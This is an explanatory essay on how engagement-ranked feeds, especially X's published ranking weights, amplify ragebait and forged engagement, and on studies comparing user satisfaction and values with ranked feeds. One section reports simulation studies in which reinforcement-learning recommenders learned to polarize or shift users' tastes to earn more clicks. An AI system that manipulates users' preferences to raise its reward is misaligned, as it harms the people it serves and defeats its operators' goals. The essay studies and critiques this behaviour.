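# How Recommender Algorithms Amplify the Manipulation of Attention, and Designs That Could Reduce It

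## How does a feed decide what people see, and how can that be manipulated?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees. On social media it produces the feed, the scrolling list of posts people see when they open the app. Some selection is unavoidable. In 2023, users of Twitter (now X) wrote roughly 500 million posts a day, and according to Twitter, the software behind its For You feed had to cut these down to a handful per person.

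The simplest feed is reverse-chronological, showing posts newest first, normally from followed accounts only. Most large platforms now default to engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the reactions they are likely to draw. The platforms record engagement, meaning reactions to an item such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time, and train models on those records to predict how each user will react to each new post. A high position gives a post more exposure, meaning that it appears on screens more often and reaches more people. Exposure does not imply that anyone was persuaded. Politicians, advertisers, propagandists and people whose income depends on their follower counts all want exposure, and ranking posts by predicted reactions makes reactions an obvious target for them.

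X is the best-documented case. It has published large parts of its ranking code since March 2023, while YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook keep theirs private (PPC Land, 2026). However, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that outsiders cannot fully check X's code.

### One feed request on X

When a user opened the For You tab in the 2023 system, the software first gathered about 1,500 candidate posts from hundreds of millions. About half came from accounts the user followed. For these accounts, a model called Real Graph estimated how likely the user and each author were to interact, and the software selected more posts from authors with higher estimates.

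The other half came from strangers. These posts were harder to choose because the user had given no direct sign of interest in the people who wrote them. Twitter used two methods. One used follows and reactions to find posts that people the user followed, or people with similar tastes, had engaged with. It supplied about 15% of the posts in the feed. The other, which supplied more, placed users and posts on a kind of map of interests. Its best-known version, SimClusters, sorted users into 145,000 communities, from groups of friends to the worldwide audience for pop culture. The more a community's members liked a post, the more closely SimClusters tied the post to that community, so likes influenced which posts were selected even before ranking.

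A neural network with about 48 million parameters then predicted how the user would react to each candidate post. From thousands of facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement, it estimated ten probabilities, one for each kind of reaction, such as liking, replying or reposting. A formula combined these probabilities into one score, and the software sorted the candidates by score.

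Twitter then used filters and rules of thumb to remove or reorder some posts in the sorted list, and finally mixed in advertisements and suggested accounts to follow. All of this took under 1.5 seconds, and Twitter ran it about 5 billion times a day.

### The score

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt this system in simulation and write the central formula as

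$$S = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that the platform gives to that reaction. The two halves of each product are different in kind. The probability is a forecast, which can be right or wrong. The weight is a decision by the company about how much a reaction ought to count.

X's ranking weights in 2023 included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Social Media Today also listed 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, and 10 for opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes.

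In this example, two posts compete for the same place in one user's feed. Post A is pleasant and uncontroversial. Post B is provocative, so fewer people will like it but many more will argue with it. The probabilities below are invented, and the example includes only three types of reaction.

| Predicted reaction | Weight (2023) | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 |
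| Repost | 1.0 | 1.0 × 0.02 = 0.02 | 1.0 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.0675 | 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.405 |
| **Score** | | **0.1375** | **0.43** |

Post B scores three times as high as Post A, although the user is more than three times as likely to like Post A and twice as likely to repost it. Nearly all of B's score comes from the chance of a reply.

In August 2026 X published a new set of weights in which a reply counts 5.0. If only that number changes, A scores 0.095 and B scores 0.175. The gap shrinks, but B still ranks higher, and with these probabilities it would do so until the reply weight fell below 1.8. Li and Gao found something similar on a larger scale, in a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election. When they used the 2026 weights for replies and quotes (reposts with a comment added), the order of posts was almost the same as under the 2023 weights,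 with a rank correlation of 0.995.

Multiplying a post's score does not necessarily multiply its reach by the same factor. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), about a rule that multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. A higher score moves a post up particular users' lists, and its reach then depends on how those users react and how the system responds to their reactions. The gain in reach could therefore be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, although many people took the rule to mean two to four times the audience.

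### What X changed in 2026, and what it kept

On 20 January 2026, X released the code of a rebuilt system. Its ranking model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. X's engineers adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by the company xAI. The old network used thousands of features, many of them designed by hand. The new one uses the history of what the user liked, replied to and shared, and X (2026) says it has no hand-engineered features. It predicts 15 reactions, four of them negative: marking a post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

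A second release, on 15 May, added a version that outsiders can run from start to finish with a small pre-trained model, along with a component that classifies posts, for example as spam. Neither release changed the last step, in which the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, with negative weights for unwelcome reactions. A different model now makes the predictions, but the company still uses weights to set how much each reaction counts, as it did in 2023. The values of those weights stayed hidden for some months because the January code omitted them, as PPC Land noted at the time.

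The weights came on 13 August, and Antipov (2026) lists the main ones in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). A like still counts 0.5 and a repost 1. A reply and a quote count 5 each, following the author counts 4, and copying the post's link counts 20. The negative weights look much larger: −31.2 for a block, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for a mute and −234 for a report.

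The weights multiply the probabilities that *this* viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports it has already received. Many people misunderstood this. They divided the last figure, 234, by the 0.5 for a like, and soon began to repeat that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to explain how the weights work. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a huge weight to have any influence. In the example above, if the user's chance of reporting Post B were a thousandth of the chance of liking it, the penalty would be about 0.007, far too small to remove B's lead.

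The sum alone also no longer determines a post's rank. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, a few thousand candidates go in, 50 survive the scoring and 35 reach the screen. Several adjustments change the scores along the way. Each further post by the same author has its score cut more, down to a quarter of the original. One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around fifteenth place. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. When two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20.

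These adjustments can rank the pleasant post, Post A, above Post B, which the cut in the reply weight could not do. If Post A comes from a friend who follows the user back and Post B comes from a stranger, A's score becomes 0.05 + 0.02 + (20 × 0.005) = 0.17, and B's becomes 0.75 × 0.175, or about 0.13.

X seems to have had this kind of case in mind. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in August that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry, and that the boost for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes the statement, in which Bier called the change a "15x boost". The code adds 15 to the weight, which makes it four times as large, so Bier's figure is loose at best. Bier's statement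 is also the only evidence for the size of the drop in ragebait.

### Two ways to manipulate attention

Someone who wants more exposure than a post would otherwise get can work on people or on the record of what people did.

One way to manipulate a feed is to post content that provokes real reactions. The ranking formula has one term for replies, and a furious reply raises it as much as a grateful one, so someone who writes to infuriate people benefits from every angry reply. They can do this without breaking any rules or using fake accounts. The model also learns from these exchanges, so if a user has argued with ten posts of a certain kind, it will predict that they will argue with the next one. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes the result as a feed that mistakes outrage for interest. The negative weights are a partial defence, but only when users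 press "not interested" or "mute", and people who are busy arguing may not.

The other way is to fake the reactions. Fake engagement is reactions from bots (automated accounts), bought accounts or people hiding who they are, meant to make content look popular. It overlaps with coordinated engagement, in which somebody organises reactions from many accounts, but coordinated engagement isn't always fake. A charity that asks its members to share a petition on Tuesday morning is coordinating engagement without deceiving anyone.

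Buying likes does not directly raise a post's score, because the weighted sum uses predicted reactions and contains no count of likes. But actual reactions affect other parts of the system. In the 2023 design, they helped decide which posts became candidates. Likes from members of a community tied a post to that community, and reactions by a user's contacts could add a stranger's post to the user's pool of candidates. The models also learn from past reactions. A forger can therefore still try to get a post in front of real people, whose predicted reactions then decide how far it goes.

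Manipulators can also forge negative signals by mass reporting an opponent's posts to lower their ranking. Comments in X's August code suggest that this has limited effect on ranking. A report mainly influences what the system shows to people who behave like the person who made it, and it counts only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post from there should therefore achieve little. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that organised reports could still influence training, moderation and safety systems outside the formula.

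The difference between the two methods matters mostly for choosing remedies. Even perfect detection of fake accounts would not stop ragebait, because the people responding to it are real. Changing how much each reaction counts in the ranking can make provocation less effective, but it does little against someone who fakes engagement, who can switch to whichever reaction now counts most. An operator can also combine the methods by writing an infuriating post, buying enough early likes to get it into circulation, and relying on real users' anger to spread it further.

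Publishing the weights might help both kinds of manipulator. Narayanan raised that risk in 2023 but did not think it justified secrecy, since platforms can detect gaming and design rankings that resist it. People clearly want to optimise for the weights. Within days of the August release, Social Media Today was telling readers that the best way to maximise reach was to get people to copy and share links.

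### Amplification needs a baseline

Amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking gives content, compared with a stated baseline. If a post would reach 400 people in a reverse-chronological feed and reaches 1,000 in the ranked one, the ranking has amplified it two and a half times relative to the chronological feed. Reaching 1,000 people is not enough to establish amplification, since the post might have been widely seen anyway because its author has many followers or because it was good.

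Li and Gao's data show how easily raw exposure can mislead. They sorted posts by whether the news sites they linked to had a low or a high reputation for accuracy. On X, the average post with a low-credibility link got about a third as many views as the average post with a high-credibility one. When they simulated a different scoring rule, which holds a post back until its predicted replies and quotes are high enough, the low-credibility posts' share of exposure fell by a further 5% to 8%, depending on how strict the rule was. So X's weighted sum favoured low-credibility posts compared with that rule, even though they got fewer views than high-credibility posts.

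The usual baseline for measuring amplification is the reverse-chronological feed, because platforms often offer one and users understand it. The study behind the 404 Media report used this baseline. In it, 715 American users of X installed a browser extension that collected both their For You feed and their Following feed, which draws on accounts they follow. This baseline isn't neutral, because a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. It also normally leaves out strangers, so a stranger's post in the ranked feed has a baseline of zero, and its amplification can't be expressed as a multiple. A researcher who used a random sample of posts as the baseline would get different figures for the same feed, so any claim that a platform amplifies something is incomplete unless it states the comparison.

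### Four yardsticks for what a feed does to knowledge

Amplification is a quantity, but whether it does harm depends on how it affects the epistemic environment, which is the conditions under which people form beliefs, including what information reaches them and how well they can judge it. No single number can measure that effect, and a change to a ranking can improve one part of the environment while damaging another. Four criteria cover most of what matters.

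The first is accuracy, or how much of what the feed shows is true. This is hard to measure because nobody has checked a post's claims when it first enters the ranking. Researchers usually judge the source instead, which works only for posts that link to a known site. Li and Gao could label about 2.2% of the 40 million posts in their collection, so the measurement left out most of what people read about an election.

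A feed can also be judged by the range of views it shows a person, because a feed that contains nothing false could still present only one side of every dispute. Showing a wide range of views often conflicts with attempts to make feeds more pleasant. Ziv Epstein, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the study that 404 Media reported on, favours giving more weight to users' stated values, but sees a danger that everyone would end up with content matching the values they already hold.

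A third test is whether people come away with a correct sense of what others think. Users almost inevitably treat a feed as a sample of opinion, but ranking by engagement makes that sample unrepresentative. Suppose one user in twenty holds some extreme view, but posts expressing it attract so many angry replies that the algorithm fills a quarter of the feed with those posts. Even if every post is sincere and any facts in them are correct, the reader will overestimate how common the view is.

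The last is resistance to forged popularity, or how little exposure a person can gain from fake reactions. It is separate from accuracy, since someone can buy likes for a true statement as easily as for a false one, and either way readers will misjudge how many people care. A reverse-chronological feed resists forged likes well because it orders posts only by time. But it doesn't protect against an operator who persuades people to follow an account and then posts every ten minutes.

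## Why would ranking by engagement promote what people say they do not want?

People's stated preferences, or what they say they want to see when asked, can differ from what they click on, and many people regret the time they spend on feeds. Ranking by predicted reactions depends on the assumption that what people choose shows what they want, which economists call revealed preference. On that assumption, someone who watches forty videos in a row wanted to watch all forty, even if they regret it later.

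One obvious explanation is money, since a platform that sells advertising gains from every extra minute of use. But Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a company that cared only about its users' happiness would have to infer it from their behaviour, and could get it wrong. They compare the company to a party host. A guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of chips may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine, but a kind host who refills the chips makes things worse for the second guest.

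### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two selves who goes through a stream of posts. The impulsive self responds only to the current post. If that post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app, and whether to stay whenever the impulsive self loses interest. The researchers count only the reflective self's benefit as the user's.

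Four quantities determine what happens:

- Value, $v$, is the average benefit of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- Opportunity cost, $W$, is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one post takes.
- Span, $q$, is the probability after each post that the reflective self still wants more.
- Moreishness, $p$, is the probability that a post makes the impulsive self carry on to the next.

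The reflective self wants an average of $1/(1-q)$ posts, and each brings a net benefit of $v-W$. After that it has had enough, but the user cannot leave until the impulsive self lets go. This takes another $p/(1-p)$ posts on average, each of which costs $W$ and brings nothing. The expected benefit $S$ and the expected number of posts viewed $T$ are therefore

$$E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

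Moreishness increases the time a user spends and reduces the benefit. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both are zero. The table shows how both change with moreishness when $v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$.

| Moreishness | Posts viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

If a platform tried increasingly moreish posts, engagement would climb from five posts to nine, and then the user would leave. Engagement peaks just before the user leaves, at ten posts, where the user gets no net benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever only moreishness varies. It would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

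The platform could also have got the user to view nine posts by finding content that held the reflective self's interest for longer. With no moreishness and a span of 8/9, the user views nine posts and gains 9 instead of 1. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell which change it has made. For the same reason, someone who wrote a browser extension to re-rank a feed in the user's interest, using only the user's clicks, could easily make the feed more moreish.

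Engagement can be misleading even when users don't act on impulse. A series of ten instructional videos may hold people longer than one short video that answers their question. Suppose moreishness is zero, value falls from 2 to 1.4 and span rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The user views ten posts instead of five, but the benefit drops from 5 to 4. According to the proof, whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than some alternative, it must either be more moreish or have both a longer span and a lower value.

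This is a theory, with no measurement of how moreish any real feed is. It assumes that post quality stays the same throughout a session and that users know roughly what a visit will be worth to them. Still, it fits ragebait well, since a post that draws someone into an argument they later regret works much like a chip. Li and Gao borrow the idea of two selves but class every reply as a thoughtful reaction, which does not fit this example well.

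### Exposure creates the reactions that justify more exposure

A platform can record reactions only to posts it has shown. Suppose two posts are equally good and 5% of viewers like each one, but the platform shows one to 1,000 people and the other to 100. The first gets 50 likes and the second gets 5. A system that ranked by likes would show the first post to even more people, and its lead would grow. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. Dividing likes by views removes part of the problem, but people may also be more willing to like a post because it is near the top or because others have already liked it.

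This effect is hard to see in ordinary life because history happens only once, and a hit looks as if it deserved to be one. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by releasing the same songs to several separate groups. They built a website where 14,341 people, most of them Americans under 25, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and visitors saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded it.

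They ran the experiment twice. In the autumn of 2004, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid, in random order. Over the following winter, 7,192 people saw them in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song was at the top, much as in a feed that ranks by popularity. In each version, each world had about 700 people, and about 1,400 others chose songs without seeing download counts. The researchers used this last group's choices as a measure of each song's quality.

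In all eight worlds, in both versions, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site sorted the songs by popularity. Quality mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

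The sorted version showed download counts and also placed more downloaded songs higher on the page, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The visitors weren't very involved, and at least half listened to no more than one song. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where there are also critics, advertising and friends' opinions.

These results matter for fake engagement too, because a forger can try to create the early lead. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' apparent popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the reversal did not last for the market as a whole.

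Another feedback loop in modern feeds involves the system's estimate of each user's tastes. If the system underestimates someone's interest in a subject, it rarely shows them that subject and so gets little evidence of its mistake. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes what happened when one of China's largest short-video platforms broke this loop while pursuing another goal.

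In spring 2022 the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling people it was late and to go to sleep. It added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users, and stopped the bonus for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The reminders reached 18.5% of the first group and 2.3% of the second. During the campaign week, late-night use among treated users rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. The increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

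Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched. When these users watched the reminders, the system corrected its estimate and began recommending more videos of that kind. In the researchers' view, it had discovered real demand and was matching users with videos better. They may be right, but their evidence is that people watched more, which would also happen if the new videos were harder to stop watching. The campaign was meant to reduce viewing at 3 a.m., so it would be odd to treat an increase as proof of a benefit.

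### Creators learn what the score rewards

So far we have assumed a fixed supply of posts, but the people who write them also respond to the ranking. Without knowing the formula, a publisher can try several kinds of post and make more of the ones that spread. Publishers who do this take exposure from those who refuse, so the mix of available posts would change even if nobody set out to exploit the ranking.

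The best-known case began as an attempt to make a feed better for people. In January 2018 Facebook announced a change to its News Feed that became known as "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the ranking already used the number of people who reacted to, commented on or shared a post, and would now also favour posts that started conversations between people, especially friends and family. Axios (2018) reported that the company would stop measuring success by time spent on the platform and look instead at engagement such as comments. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave users' well-being as one reason, citing a growing body of research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for it (Columbia Journalism Review [CJR], 2021).

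People comment on posts that make them angry, so a comment doesn't necessarily show that someone values a post, even though it takes more effort than scrolling past a video. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive material was going viral and that this encouraged publishers to produce more of it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), describes his example, a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. The list had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed.

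Peretti had a stake, since the change favoured friends over publishers. Facebook's own researchers, who didn't have that motive, reached a similar conclusion. Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) quotes the Journal's report that they found publishers and political parties were changing their posts to provoke outrage, because comments and reactions brought success on Facebook. The researchers also wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Other staff warned that the change was making the platform angrier. These memos are good evidence of what the company knew, but they don't separate the effect of the 2018 change from other developments in politics and publishing at the time.

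Facebook spokesman Andy Stone, quoted by the News Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, disputed the broader charge. He said that ranking changes were not to blame for the world's divisions, and that these had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the researchers' point. Inflaming old divisions can still be profitable, and a ranking that favours comments can make it more profitable.

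### Could a feed learn to change what people want?

A ranking based on predicted reactions to the next post accounts only for immediate engagement. Engineers can also train a recommender to maximise engagement over weeks or months, usually with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the most reward. Because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, such a system could increase its reward by changing the user's tastes, even if no engineer intended it to.

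*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines a system as exploiting user tampering if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations did not affect users' preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The software made 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a reward for clicks. The strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. They also built in a simple form of polarization, in which seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

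The software learned to take advantage of this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which got few clicks but made them more partisan. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which these users now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to polarize the centrist, since that would not have increased clicks.

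The manipulation brought the system surprisingly little extra reward. A crude alternative, which picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best, got similar rewards. A designer could therefore avoid this strategy with little loss of reward, but when Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, the system kept learning it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes drift towards what they expect the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes were more predictable and so easier to keep engaged. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained for long-term engagement. Besides engagement, they measured how well each system's choices would have suited users' initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.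 Higher numbers are better in every column.

| System | Engagement | Fit with starting tastes | Fit with tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training raised engagement by 31% by shifting users' tastes to ones that were easier to satisfy. Judged by the users' original tastes, its recommendations would have been worth nothing. Adding the other two measures to the training goal largely prevented this, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-term system. The short-sighted system shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

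Both teams showed this in simulation, with users whose tastes could be moved in a profitable direction. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which the incentive to manipulate would lead to manipulation. The simulations are good evidence that ordinary training can find a manipulative strategy where one exists, but they don't show whether real users can be moved in this way. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative preference shifting happens in practice.

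Newer work has not supplied that measurement. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) is a mathematical model of people who can choose to ignore recommendations. Opinions run from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). Someone who clicks on everything ends up with a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinion the platform keeps showing them. If the original opinion has a weight of 0.7, a person who starts at −1 and sees only +1 ends up at −0.4. People who steadily reduce their clicking return to their original opinion, and those who adjust their clicking as they go can keep the change within a limit. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds the influence of friends and finds conditions under which people do better by skipping some recommendations, even though they see less content. Ignoring recommendations requires restraint,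 which the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model lacks.

Spotify has tried optimising for the long term with real listeners. Recommenders commonly predict whether someone will briefly engage with an item. The system in *Impatient Bandits* (2025) also predicts whether they will form a lasting habit of listening to it. In repeated tests, this increased engagement with the app and helped listeners form lasting relationships with creators. These results are encouraging, but engagement would rise whether the system had found what people liked or changed it. The sleep-reminder experiment is similarly ambiguous, although a single short video seems more likely to have revealed a taste for celebrities than to have created one.

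### The case for engagement

The most practical argument for ranking by engagement is that engagement data is abundant. Users produce it just by using the platform, while surveys, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, yield orders of magnitude less data. A platform can't survey a billion people about every post. Low engagement can also be a sign that the ranking is bad. Mosseri (2016), in *Building a Better News Feed for You*, argued that if Facebook ranks posts badly, people don't engage and leave dissatisfied.

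In many cases engagement does measure real interest. In the music experiment, the songs with the highest star ratings were also the ones listeners were most likely to download, with a correlation of 0.87. People rated each song just before deciding whether to download it, so the correlation suggests that downloads reflected what they liked at the time, but it doesn't show that they were still glad of the song a week later.

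The two-selves model supports a limited version of the same defence. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the greatest benefit available if no post is very moreish and all posts have about the same value. Moreishness and value can also rise together. A funnier post, for example, may be both harder to put down and more worth reading. In that case, the benefit to users rises with engagement up to a point and then falls.

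Surveys can also misrepresent what people want. Salganik and colleagues asked their participants about a band called Peter on Fire, which did not exist. About 14% said they had heard of it, and another 2% said they knew it well. The researchers attributed this to people giving answers they think will make a good impression. Someone who tells a platform that they want more foreign news, and then skips every foreign story, may be describing the person they would like to be. A person who enjoys silly videos but feels guilty about them might also reasonably object that the model gives no weight to the impulsive self's pleasure.

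Kleinberg and colleagues suggest keeping engagement data and using a small number of survey answers to find out where those data can be trusted. A platform could ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then starts to fall, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. The platform could also ask how much time people had wanted to spend and compare that with the time they spent. In the example above, wanting five posts and viewing nine would indicate a moreishness of 0.8. Reducing that gap to zero would be the wrong target, though, because a user who never opens the app has no gap.

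## What do engagement-ranked feeds amplify in practice?

Outside researchers usually study amplification with an audit, in which they record what a ranked feed shows and compare it with a baseline. The feed may belong to a real user or to a sock puppet, an account that researchers create and control. X is the easiest large platform to audit because it offers a ranked For You feed and a Following feed side by side. TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so auditors there mostly compare one account with another.

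### Angrier posts, and politics people would rather not see

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected posts from the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, a month before the company published its code. A Chrome extension copied the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view, and the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. They shuffled the posts together and asked participants what emotions each post's author was expressing, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also asked about partisan slant, hostility towards an opposing group, and whether the post made the reader think better or worse of each side.

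The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers varied in the chronological feed. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 standard deviations is a move from the 50th percentile to about the 68th, while a shift of 0.06 reaches only about the 52nd.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all posts | +0.47 |
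| Anger expressed by authors, political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards an opposing group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

The last two rows limit what critics of engagement ranking can claim from this audit. Overall, people slightly preferred the posts the ranking chose, and it did worse than showing the newest posts only on politics. Milli and colleagues had also expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, since companies test whether their rankings bring users back. Instead, readers felt more of every emotion the survey covered, including sadness and anxiety. Twitter's internal tests had already found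 that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so on politics, people's stated preferences conflicted with how they spent their time.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and a larger share were Democrats (56% versus 43%). They judged the posts one at a time in a questionnaire, which is a more deliberate way to read than scrolling.

### Re-ranking by what users said they wanted

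Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. For each person, they scored about twenty different posts, giving a post 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. They kept the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random.

Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. Its political posts were less partisan and less hostile. However, nearly all of the political improvement came from showing readers a narrower range of views. They saw fewer posts by their opponents, and therefore fewer attacks on their own party, while attacks on the opponents remained about as common. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from their opinions after reading the engagement-ranked posts.

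A small change to the scoring avoided much of this. With only three possible answers, many posts tied, and the researchers tried breaking ties by ranking posts that expressed hostility towards an opposing group below those that didn't. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more posts from their own side.

Both versions chose from only twenty posts, about half of which Twitter's own ranking had picked. Few of the twenty may have been civil posts from the other side. A platform choosing from 1,500 posts might find more that people would welcome, but it would have to predict the survey answers for nearly all 1,500, which this experiment did not attempt.

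### Users' values and the role of replies

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), the study that 404 Media reported on, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people about their values rather than about individual posts. They recruited 715 participants in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and had them rate 19 values, such as caring, tradition and concern for nature, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then measured which values made posts from accounts each participant followed more likely to appear in the For You feed.

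The study compared the resulting orderings of values with each person's own, using a correlation that runs from +1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse). The values in posts from followed accounts correlated with users' own at 0.30, so people had chosen sources that broadly suited them. The values the ranking promoted correlated with users' own at −0.15. The ranking favoured posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and the protection of nature.

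The correlation between X's ranking and users' values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A second study found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The evidence that the ranking worked against users' values is therefore fairly solid for Democrats, while for Republicans the two were nearly unrelated. Yet both groups thought the ranking was mildly in line with their values, Republicans more so than Democrats.

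Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the gap. They recorded what participants did on X over the next 24 hours and compared the participants' own values with those in the posts they reacted to.

| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted what they agreed with. Their replies had almost no relation to their values, and among Democrats the relation was slightly negative. Replies were only 6.8% of reactions, but under the 2023 weights a predicted reply counted far more than a predicted like. If a Democrat argues with right-wing posts, the system could therefore recommend more of those posts, leading to more replies.

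The partisan difference may also arise simply because Democrats see more posts they want to dispute. Across the platform, the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies expressed values closer to those of Republicans. Epstein told 404 Media that he could not yet say whether the cause was the supply of right-wing content or a difference in how partisans react.

The direct evidence about replies is also thin. It comes from 961 reactions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI went further in its summary, saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In these data, that is true of replies at most. Likes and reposts, which were far more common, were more likely on content users agreed with.

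### What 1,120 invented users can show

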